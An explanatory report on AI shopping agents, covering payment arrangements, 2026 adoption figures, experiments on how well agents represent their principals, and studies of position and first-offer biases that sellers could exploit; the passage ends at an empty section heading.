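# Markets with AI agents as buyers: how they could be designed, and what trust and certification would require

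## What is an AI buyer, and what buying do agents do today?

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses, negotiates or pays for goods or services on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most buying agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with tools that let it open web pages, fill in forms and send payments. Online shops were built for human customers, who browse, compare, type in a card number and click. In 2026 several technology companies offered consumers agents that can do all of this, including Meta's Muse, which appeared in September. Agents still make well under 1% of online purchases, and in most consumer cases a person approves the total before payment.

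### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a man asks an agent for a good television under $600, to arrive by Saturday, and doesn't think to mention that he owns a games console. The agent first has to work out what he needs. A competent shop assistant would ask whether he plays games, but agents often don't. In the autumn of 2026, the card network Visa sent 22 personal agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread preferences or didn't know what to ask, and some of them failed to ask whether the television had to work with games. An agent that remembered the console from an earlier conversation wouldn't need to ask, but early in 2026 the payments company Stripe still described that sort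 of long-term memory as a future development, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*.

The agent then searches. It can get through more listings in a minute than the man could in an evening, provided it can read them. In Stripe's *Beyond checkout*, a conference talk, Darren Moore of the payments firm Klarna described a sportswear brand with 160,000 products in stock, of which agents could find only about 10,000 because the listings lacked the standard barcode number that lets software recognise the same product in different shops. (Klarna sells a catalogue service that addresses this problem, so Moore had a reason to pick a bad case.) Missing details also affect how the agent compares products, so it may choose a worse television for the man because that one has a fuller listing. Moore said that agents rank on total price, including shipping,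 and that a product with no stated delivery time drops out of any search with a deadline.

Buyers can negotiate an insurance policy or a lease, unlike a television in a shop, which usually has a posted price. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes agents that could bargain over such purchases with several sellers at once, which few people have the patience to do.

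Under the arrangement Stripe announced with Meta, Muse shows the consumer the total in the chat and pays once the consumer approves it. At the million or more businesses that accept Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, Muse uses a payment method the consumer has already saved. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase. Muse doesn't receive the consumer's underlying payment details in either case.

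The television arrives on Friday with a cracked screen. In principle, an agent could open the return, argue with the shop and follow up on the refund, but for now the man will probably write to the shop himself. Allison Xu, who works on agent payments at Stripe, said in the talk with Moore that the company was still early in building for what happens after checkout.

### Four kinds of AI buyer

The man in this example decided that he wanted a television, and the money was his. Other AI buyers differ from this one in who decides what a purchase is for and whose money is spent, which affects what it would mean for them to buy badly.

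The simplest buying software executes a fixed order. When a printer reorders its own ink at a set price, its owner has already chosen the product, the seller and what triggers an order, so the software makes no choices. If it orders the wrong ink, either the instruction was wrong or the software malfunctioned.

The television agent is a delegate. The person sets the purpose and the budget, and the agent chooses which television to buy. A delegate can follow every instruction and still choose poorly, but the person can at least look at the television and judge the choice.

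A task buyer is an agent that buys what it needs to finish another job. For example, a company asks an agent for a report on the housing market, and the agent pays for a dataset, rents computing time and hires a second agent to draw the charts. The company decides what the report is for and supplies the money, but it didn't ask for the dataset and may not know the agent bought one. This makes a bad purchase harder to notice. It also makes approving each purchase a nuisance, which may explain Xu's observation that business purchases with no human in the loop had begun to emerge, while consumer purchases largely still involved a human.

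The last possible kind is an independent buyer, an agent that would spend a budget on its own goals. It would have no principal, so it couldn't be judged by whether it served one. Nearly all the existing evidence concerns delegates and task buyers, and most of the publicly available numbers concern delegates. The kinds can overlap. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out the trip to Lisbon" has delegated some choices and left others for the agent to discover, such as whether to buy travel insurance at all.

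### Mandates, transaction costs and two ways to fail

A delegate needs some statement of its limits, and a mandate is a machine-readable one. It sets out what the agent may buy, on what terms and up to what amount. A mandate for the television might allow the agent to buy one set for at most $600 including delivery, from a seller that accepts returns, and be valid until Saturday. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, lists three requirements for trustworthy agent payments. They are a scope of authorisation like this one, a verifiable identity for the agent, and a way to trace its actions to a person who can withdraw the authority. One way to convey a mandate is through a payment protocol, the shared technical rules an agent follows to present its authority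 to a seller.

A mandate limits the damage an agent can do. It does much less to secure a good purchase, since a poor television at $599 satisfies every term above. So far, most consumers have not relied on full mandates. When Stripe opened Link to agents in the spring of 2026, an agent filed a spend request and the user reviewed and approved it. Payments Dive also reports that the wallet's owner approved each purchase. Shopifreaks' *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* (2026) notes that user-set spending limits were to come later. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November, is closer to a standing mandate because, according to Wahba, it lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

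Economists usually explain delegation by transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them, apart from the price itself. For the television, these are the evenings spent reading reviews, the forms and the emails about the cracked screen. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs shape how firms and markets are organised. According to LaMontagne's summary of "The Coasean Singularity?", a paper by MIT researchers, if agents make these costs collapse, people might enter markets they now avoid because the effort isn't worth it, such as haggling over a lease. Agents might also displace human intermediaries. Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, says people use these intermediaries because they cost less than doing the job oneself, have expertise the customer lacks, or have done the same transaction many more times. An AI agent can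 offer all three advantages, so the researchers expect consumer agents to gain ground where brokers already work, in housing, recruitment, insurance and finance.

Lower transaction costs benefit the principal only if the purchase is a good one, and a market can fail the principal in two ways. The first is that the agent does not pursue what the principal wants. It may misunderstand, as the agents in Visa's test did, or its maker may have other interests. LaMontagne reports the researchers' distinction between a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes, and a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from shop to shop. A platform's own agent may never show a rival's product, and most users would still find it helpful and not notice the omission. An agent the user has chosen can be biased too, because of how its maker earns money.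 Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Muse is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover its running costs from fees on the purchases it completes. Meta would then earn no fee when the best advice is not to buy.

The other problem is that the seller knows more than the buyer and the agent do. For example, the shop may know that one customer in ten returns this model. Even a perfectly loyal agent can pay too much if it lacks such information. Having all the facts doesn't make an agent loyal, though, and it can still steer its principal wrong. The two problems need different remedies because a spending cap doesn't reveal defects and better product data doesn't address a maker's fees.

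### What agents bought in 2026

Published figures on AI shopping mix several things. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a report from Forter, a fraud-prevention firm that screens orders for a network of merchants, separates them. AI-referred traffic is people who click through to a shop from an assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are those placed by the agent. A person approves some agentic orders at the last step, while others go through without that approval.

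About half of online shoppers already consult AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (July 2026). Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) gives a slightly higher share for the November sales. Wahba cites a report by the consultancy Kearney that credits Amazon's shopping assistant with $12 billion of additional sales in a year, 2% of the company's business. Yet the consultancy Bain found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' sites. AI could influence many purchases and still bring in few visits, because a shopper may ask an assistant what to buy and then go to the shop unaided. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes the same gap from the retailers' side. Any figure for "influenced" sales therefore depends heavily on how its compiler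 defined influence.

Agents' orders are easier to count, because someone has to process the payment. Muse and two other agents, Grok and Instinct, pay through Stripe's wallet. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same shopping days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind, 2,000 times as much. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) gives an average agent order of $248 for the first three of those days, so the $20 million probably represents about 80,000 purchases.

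The growth rates sound much more impressive, but they can reflect a small starting base. Agent spending through Link reached 115 times its level of September 1, a pace of more than $1 billion a year, according to FinWave Japan. That implies agents were spending roughly $24,000 a day on September 1. The same caution applies to Forter's count of agentic orders over the holiday week, which was 197 times that of the previous year's peak season. The figures are consistent with both favorable and unfavorable views of the growth. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, called agentic buying "a three-month-old technology", while Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, told the *New York Times* that the growth was disappointing.

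FinWave Japan's breakdown also shows what people use agents to buy. Flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of agent spending in early and mid-November. On Black Friday, retail made up 63%, with electronics driving much of the growth, and individual retail purchases ranged from under a dollar to more than $10,000. Household administration accounted for about 5% at the end of the month. So far, agents seem mostly to be handling purchases that people would otherwise make themselves, rather than working in the brokers' markets that the MIT researchers expected them to enter first. However, data from a consumer wallet would hardly include house purchases or job searches.

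Of consumers who made one purchase through an agent, 56% made a second, and of those who made nine, 78% made a tenth. The 78% figure is less informative than it seems, because anyone who reaches nine purchases was already keen. The 56% figure may be too low, because 41% of the users over the sales weekend were new and had had little time to buy again.

Estimates of agents' share of all shopping are all very small, but they vary widely. Manic puts it at one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bain's estimate of 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the head of the consultancy Accenture Song, who said agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Bain's share of transactions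 is about 25 times Manic's. Bain's two percentages also imply that an agent's order is worth half the average, while Forter finds that agents' orders are more than twice as large as direct ones, $218 against $98. Bain is presumably counting something else, or counting in countries where agents buy cheaper things. For the United States, Manic's figure looks more accurate because it is of the same order of magnitude as Stripe's one dollar in 2,000, or 0.05%.

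Forecasts of AI commerce vary widely. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" in the United States will rise from just under $50 billion in 2026, about 3% of e-commerce, to nearly $300 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure is dozens of times the annual pace of agent spending that Stripe measured, so it must consist largely of sales that AI influenced. The World Economic Forum article repeats an estimate from McKinsey, another consultancy, that agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030. LaMontagne cites $175 billion for the same year. These last two figures differ by a factor of at least 17, so they are unlikely to measure the same thing. The head of Accenture Song made a prediction that can be checked sooner, that agents could make 10% of the same holiday purchases in 2027.

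### Advice yes, wallet no

Surveys suggest that agents place far fewer orders than they give advice partly because many people don't trust them with money. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research in which people were comfortable with AI advice, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. Some people may not want the help at all. Landymore quotes a marketing director, Bryan MacDonald, as saying that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved".

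Distrust can't be the whole explanation, however. If nearly a quarter of adults would let AI handle a transaction and agents place perhaps one order in several thousand, then most people who are willing to use an agent aren't doing so. Limited availability must be part of the reason. Muse was about two months old on Black Friday, and Faisal notes that Link's agent payments worked only in the United States and Canada. It is also easy to tell a pollster that you trust an agent with a payment. The people who did buy through Link mostly gave up less control than the survey question implies, since they saw the total and approved it before the agent could pay.

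## How well do agents represent the people they buy for?

A consumer who approves an agent's purchase sees the product and the total price, but not what a better agent would have bought. When the purchase turns out badly, either the agent didn't know what the consumer wanted or it knew and traded badly, and both can happen even if the agent is entirely loyal. For example, an agent might buy a television unsuited to the consumer's games console because nobody mentioned the console. Another might know about the console and find the right television, but pay $580 to a seller who would have taken $520.

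Telling these causes apart requires an independent record, not made by the agent, of what the principal wanted. Shops don't keep such a record, so the best evidence comes from experiments, particularly two that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran on its own staff.

### Why an agent's purchase is weak evidence of preference

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy. If a woman pays $15 for a paperback, she presumably values it at $15 or more, because she knows her own taste and is spending her own money, though people also buy things on impulse and regret them. If her agent buys the paperback, the sale shows only that the agent thought she would want it at that price. The agent may be wrong for several further reasons. She probably described her taste in only a sentence or two, and the agent had to interpret that description and guess at whatever she left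 out. Its choice also reflects any biases its model has about products.

An agent's mistakes about what its principal wants also affect other people, because sellers decide what to stock by looking at sales. The mistakes of many separate shoppers partly cancel out, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same guess about a preference the principal hasn't stated, so their mistakes add up. An agent that learns its principal's taste from past purchases would also be learning partly from its own earlier guesses.

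The underlying problem is that the agent has to choose between options its principal never compared for it. *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) argues that many attractive ways of running a market go unused because they need preference data that people find burdensome to provide. In the paper's experiment, people described in their own words how they felt about roles they might be assigned. A language model turned each description into cardinal utilities, which are numbers for how much more a person wants one role than another, and the researchers used these to allocate the roles. They conclude that language models can elicit such data effectively. But the participants were writing about the roles on offer, whereas a shopper usually describes a need without knowing which products exist, so the agent has to guess more.

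Some of this guessing is reasonable because it saves users effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. A user may sensibly accept a slightly worse paperback to avoid writing more than a three-line brief.

### Project Swap: mostly a failure of information

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how much of people's preferences is lost when agents act for them. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated swaps with one another on an open trading floor, aiming to get each person a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, which gave the researchers a record of their preferences to check the agents against.

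An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent put 27 or 28 of them in the right order, where random guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but 61% is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 100% of a perfect match.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing markets for AI traders, reports results for 201 people whose books were traded by agents. Measured by the participants' own rankings, the outcomes scored 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. The attainable score is presumably below 1 because two people can't take home the same copy. Imprecise representation of preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall.

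A shortfall like this can come from missing information or from bad trading. Suppose a reader prefers family sagas to thrillers, but her agent ranks them the other way and swaps her saga for a thriller. The trade is a gain by the agent's ranking and a loss by hers. The agent traded correctly on the ranking it had, so the loss comes from missing information. If the agent had the right ranking and still failed to get a saga from a willing partner, the loss would come from bad trading. One can separate the two causes across a whole market by comparing how well the trades turned out by the agents' rankings with how well they turned out by people's own.

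The total shortfall was 0.34, and 85% of that is about 0.29, which leaves about 0.05 for everything else, including bad trading. If the parts simply add up, agents with accurate knowledge and the same trading skill would have brought people to about 0.84. But the parts may not simply add up. In a simulated prediction market that Chen and colleagues built, perfecting the supply of information raised the market's score by 0.09 when done before any other improvement and by 0.33 when done last. Good information is more useful to agents that can act on it. The 85% is therefore specific to these agents and this market, and the share would probably be different in a market for printer paper, where most buyers want much the same thing.

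Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, varying the models and the agents' instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is compatible with the 85% figure, because negotiation accounted for little of what people lost in the original market. If an agent misjudges someone's taste, negotiating better makes it more likely to get them the wrong book.

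### Project Deal: what a weaker model costs

A book swap is a poor test of how much bad bargaining hurts people, because books are cheap and taste in them is personal. An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, used money. It was run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, and it measured the agent quality gap, which is the difference in outcomes between people represented by stronger models and those represented by weaker ones.

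The researchers recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets would be carried out, and participants didn't know which market it was until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and handed them over.

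The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
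| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its principal around 12 or 13% on each deal, whether buying or selling. The loss could be much larger on individual deals. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

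The price estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities. A narrower comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other gave a difference of $3.64 in Opus's favour.

The difference in the number of deals looks more important than the few dollars on each. In the real market the average person took part in 5.4 deals, so two more is a large increase. An extra $2.68 for a seller comes from a buyer, while a missed deal can leave both worse off. But more deals are better only if people wanted what their agents bought, and one man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

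Telling an agent to bargain harder made almost no difference to prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was not significant after accounting for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The agents did follow their instructions; for example, one participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept it up through every negotiation. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects performance. Anthropic's two experiments agree that aggressive instructions had little effect, but both used the same company's models and similar participants.

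### Why the weaker side didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they ended up with under Opus higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

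With so few people, the split in that ranking would have had to be 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people didn't notice, because any sense of having done badly ought to show up there.

Anthropic didn't design the experiment to find out why, but the set-up suggests some reasons. Both $38 and $65 are plausible prices for a broken bike, so someone who saw only one of the deals would have no reason to complain. The two missing deals are even harder to notice, because a sale that didn't happen doesn't appear in anyone's results. Ordinary customers would have less to compare than the participants did, because they would see the results of only one market, while the researchers showed participants all four.

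Luck also makes differences between agents hard to see. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which Claude models traded for principals. Under one set of rules, people represented by Sonnet earned on average $12.50 more per episode than people represented by Haiku, a weaker model. That gap was only 0.67 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If profits roughly follow a bell curve, a person with the weaker agent would still beat a randomly chosen person with the stronger one about a third of the time, so people could not tell from one or two results which agent they had.

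Some participants may not have lost anything they cared about. One told Claude that since the market was among coworkers, it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold a colleague something for $3 less, it may have represented him well, though the sale would count as a failure on the price measures. Such preferences can't explain the whole result, because the same people had the same wishes under both models, but they are a reason not to count every lost dollar as a loss to the principal.

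### How far the gap extends beyond one office

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from a single AI company who traded cheap household goods with colleagues, using money from their employer. The buying and selling agents were all Claude models, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the stronger one gets better deals, though less of one in the finding that customers can't tell the difference.

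Some support comes from outside Anthropic. In 2025 Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied agents negotiating with each other over consumer purchases, and Anthropic considers its price results similar to their findings on model size and negotiating ability. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) groups their study with others that test whether agents keep to explicit constraints, such as a dollar budget. It summarises their results as large disparities in performance between agents, along with overspending and unreasonable transactions. Going over budget is worse than paying $2.45 too much for a lamp, though a hard spending limit could prevent it. Simulated purchases lack the real goods and real owners of Anthropic's market, so the two kinds of study have different weaknesses, and it's reassuring that their results agree.

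The size of the gap in any given market is much less certain, because it depends on the market's rules. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the $12.50 advantage appeared when the market paid a monitoring agent for finding new evidence. When the market paid for each report instead, the monitor flooded it with repeats, and the advantage of having Sonnet fell to $2.90, which was less than the margin of error, even though the traders were the same models. Only six simulated worlds used Claude agents, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they do suggest that the size of the gap can't be predicted from the models alone.

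### The cost of telling an agent more

If agents fail mostly because they know too little about their principals, telling them more should help, but Alavi and Nozari found a drawback. They tested whether a seller could infer a buyer's willingness to pay, the most the buyer would give for the product, from the way the buyer's agent shops. A seller that knew this amount could charge just under it.

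In one experiment, a buying agent shopped for wireless headphones in a conversation of up to four turns with a selling agent. The researchers set the consumer's willingness to pay at one of six levels between $50 and $500. In half the conversations, they gave the buying agent a description of the consumer with no dollar figure, such as a mid-career consultant who travels a lot and wants strong noise cancellation and a reliable premium product. In the other half, they gave it a maximum budget in dollars and told it to keep the number strictly confidential. Another language model then read the conversation, without seeing the product catalogue, and estimated the most the consumer would pay. There were 720 conversations, 60 for each combination of willingness to pay and type of instruction.

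For every extra $100 that the consumer was willing to pay, the estimate rose by an average of $100 when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Individual estimates were off by an average of $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets. An error of $48 is still small enough to distinguish a consumer who would pay $100 from one who would pay $300.

The researchers deleted every mention of occupation, lifestyle, possessions and money from the conversations, but this barely helped, and the estimate still rose by $93 per $100. The way the agent shopped still revealed what kind of consumer it represented. An agent acting for a student on a tight budget deliberates over a $40 difference, and one acting for an audiophile asks about audio features. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence: an agent told to represent a certain kind of person behaves consistently as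 that person would. This differs from failing to keep a secret, because the agent with the description had no number to reveal and broke no instruction. They argue that telling the agent to be discreet therefore can't solve the problem. They suggest changing how delegation works, for example by putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller or by rotating profiles, and accept that each of these gives up some personalisation.

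This result may not carry over to real shoppers. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a price level, and the language model making the estimates was good at recognising the intended level. Many real consultants spend little on headphones, and a seller using this method might quote them too much, because it would learn what language models expect consultants to pay. The experiment also measured only what a seller could infer, and no seller in it raised a price. Still, a seller could profit from estimates that are right on average but wrong for some customers.

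This makes it hard for the principal to decide what to disclose. Saying that the headphones are for long flights helps the agent find a good pair, but it also suggests that the principal has money. Stating only a budget reveals less but leaves the agent to guess everything else.

### What better models could and couldn't fix

Bad trading should largely disappear as models improve, because mistakes like overspending or asking $40 for a ruby that will fetch $65 are failures of skill. But skill can earn only so much, since no agent can get a seller to go below the lowest price it will accept, and many shops don't bargain at all.

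Better models won't close the agent quality gap by themselves, because the gap comes from some people having better models than others. When two agents haggle over a bike, a better price for one principal is a worse price for the other. If every model improved but some people still had better ones, the people with weaker models could keep losing a few dollars per deal. In Project Deal's all-Opus markets, everyone had the same model because the researchers assigned it. Outside an experiment, whether people had equally good models would depend on availability and price.

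Missing information is a harder problem. A more capable model could certainly do better than 61% from the same five-minute chat, by asking sharper questions, drawing more from the answers and recognising when it was unsure. But a short chat can reveal only so much. Two people can give identical answers about what they like to read and still want different books, and even the most capable agent would have to ask another question to get both of them the right one. Each further question takes some of the effort the person was using an agent to save. A long memory of earlier conversations would reduce that effort, but it would also give the agent a more detailed character to play in front of sellers, and Alavi and Nozari expect an agent that plays its role more faithfully to reveal more.

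One man ended up with two snowboards because his agent judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already owned one. Without that information, a more capable model might have chosen the same board with even greater confidence.

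## How do AI buyers choose, and how do sellers exploit it?

Even an agent that knew its principal's taste perfectly would have to choose among offers that sellers wrote. Sellers control an offer's wording and how fast they reply, while the platform controls the offer's position and labels. In experiments, each of these four factors has changed what agents buy, in some cases by as much as a large discount would.

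### From a list of offers to a choice

When a language model shops, the offers become part of its input, alongside the principal's request and the developer's instructions. The model then writes some reasoning, picks a product and calls a tool to add it to the basket. No separate step scores every offer by the same rule unless the developer adds one. The choice depends on the whole input, including parts unrelated to the product.

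The order of the offers can matter because models don't weigh every part of a long input equally. Wording can matter because a model may react differently to two sentences that state the same fact. A label such as "sponsored" adds words that may sway the model, and a longer list adds text about products that don't suit the principal. When selling agents send their offers as messages, timing matters because the buying agent can pay for the first offer before it sees the second.

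### Position, price and labels

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured several of these effects in a mock online shop. They took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, showed them to an agent in two rows of four, and told it to pick a good product for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the positions, altering prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels at random. Because the labels were random, product quality couldn't explain any extra sales of labelled products.

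They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It scores each listing by adding up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks a listing is e raised to the listing's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight listings. The table shows what the fitted scores imply for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

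| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. Advertising made them slightly less likely to choose a product, and the platform's endorsement made them much more likely to. The effect of position is harder to defend, since a product's row doesn't change its quality. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the score falls by 1.623 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price. A seller that moved to the top row could therefore multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623), or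 about 2.1, before the higher price cancelled the benefit. The same move would offset nearly as large a price increase with GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini. The experiment used moderate price changes, so the doubling is probably an extrapolation, but the effect is clearly large.

GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand two, so a shop can't find one layout that treats sellers equally under every agent. An update could also change the pattern, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row in its preview version to favouring the top row in its official release.

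The agents also made simpler errors. Allouah and colleagues showed them listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, so no principal's taste could justify choosing another. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the listing rated 0.1 stars higher in 29% of trials.

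### Microsoft's simulated market

The mock shop tested a single choice from a fixed page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a whole market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. In the main experiments, 100 customers wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and 300 businesses could serve them. All the people, menus and prices were synthetic.

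A customer's agent began with a request, such as one for a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searched a catalogue of business names and descriptions and messaged the businesses it chose. Their agents answered questions and sent order proposals with items and prices. The customer's agent then accepted one proposal by sending a simulated payment.

The researchers scored each purchase as value times fit, minus price. Value was twice the average price of the items. Fit was 1 if the order included every item and amenity the customer required, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer requires live music and the average price is $20, so the value is $40. A matching meal bought for $18 scores $22, and the same meal at a restaurant without live music scores minus $18. Consumer welfare was the sum of these scores over all completed purchases. This measure is harsh,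 since most diners would still get some value from a meal without live music, but it makes mistakes easy to count.

In the perfect search condition, the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and several other leading models then came close to the highest possible welfare, which suggests that they could ask the right questions and compare a few good options. In a more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results matched on menu items. They did worse, but the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because the rule left out amenities.

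Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result is a poor guide to what it could do. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the same experiments, reports that Claude often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. The researchers suspect that extra results both fill the agent's input with irrelevant text and lead it to contact unsuitable businesses. Proposals from those businesses may arrive early, and agents tend to accept early proposals.

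That last habit, first-proposal bias, was the strongest that Bansal and colleagues found. Given three competing proposals, agents accepted the first 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The researchers put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor: the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first restaurant proposal 93% of the time, and GPT-4o always did. The published restaurant shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, so the exact ratios are rough. But even 12 wins out of 15 for the first proposal, the share for one of the weaker models, would be very unlikely if timing made no difference.

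First-proposal bias is different from favouring whatever comes first on a list. Bansal and colleagues tested for list-position bias separately by putting three identical businesses in the search results, and the leading models chose each position about equally often. This seems to conflict with the large position effects that Allouah and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. The results may differ because the agents in Microsoft's market could question the businesses before buying, while those in the mock shop had to choose from eight listings on one screen.

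How much buyers lose by routinely accepting the first proposal depends on how often a better offer was about to arrive. If three restaurants offer the same meal at the same price, a person in a hurry would also take the first offer, and would lose nothing by it.

### When speed wins more sales than quality

Suppose two restaurants each offer an agent a dinner for $20. The first offer arrives after one second and is for a meal worth $24 to the customer. The second arrives four seconds later and is for a meal worth $30. The customer would gain $4 from the first meal and $10 from the second. If the agent takes the first offer 80% of the time and otherwise waits and picks the better meal, the customer gains $5.20 on average, about half of the $10 the better meal would have given.

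Suppose there are 1,000 such orders a month, each of which earns a restaurant $5 in profit. The fast restaurant sells 800 dinners and the better one sells 200. If the better restaurant replied first, it would win all 1,000 orders and earn another $4,000. If the fast restaurant improved its cooking enough to offer the better meal, it would gain only the other 200 orders, worth $1,000. Replying first is therefore worth four times as much to a restaurant as having the better meal, although the customer would happily wait four seconds for a better dinner.

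Sellers in such a market would invest in faster servers and in offers written before anyone has read the request or checked whether the kitchen is busy. Once both restaurants had done this, luck would decide which offer came first, and both would have spent money without improving the food. Bad reviews and lost repeat business would presumably hurt the worse restaurant over time, but Microsoft's market had neither because its agents didn't learn from past purchases.

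### Which effects persist in newer models

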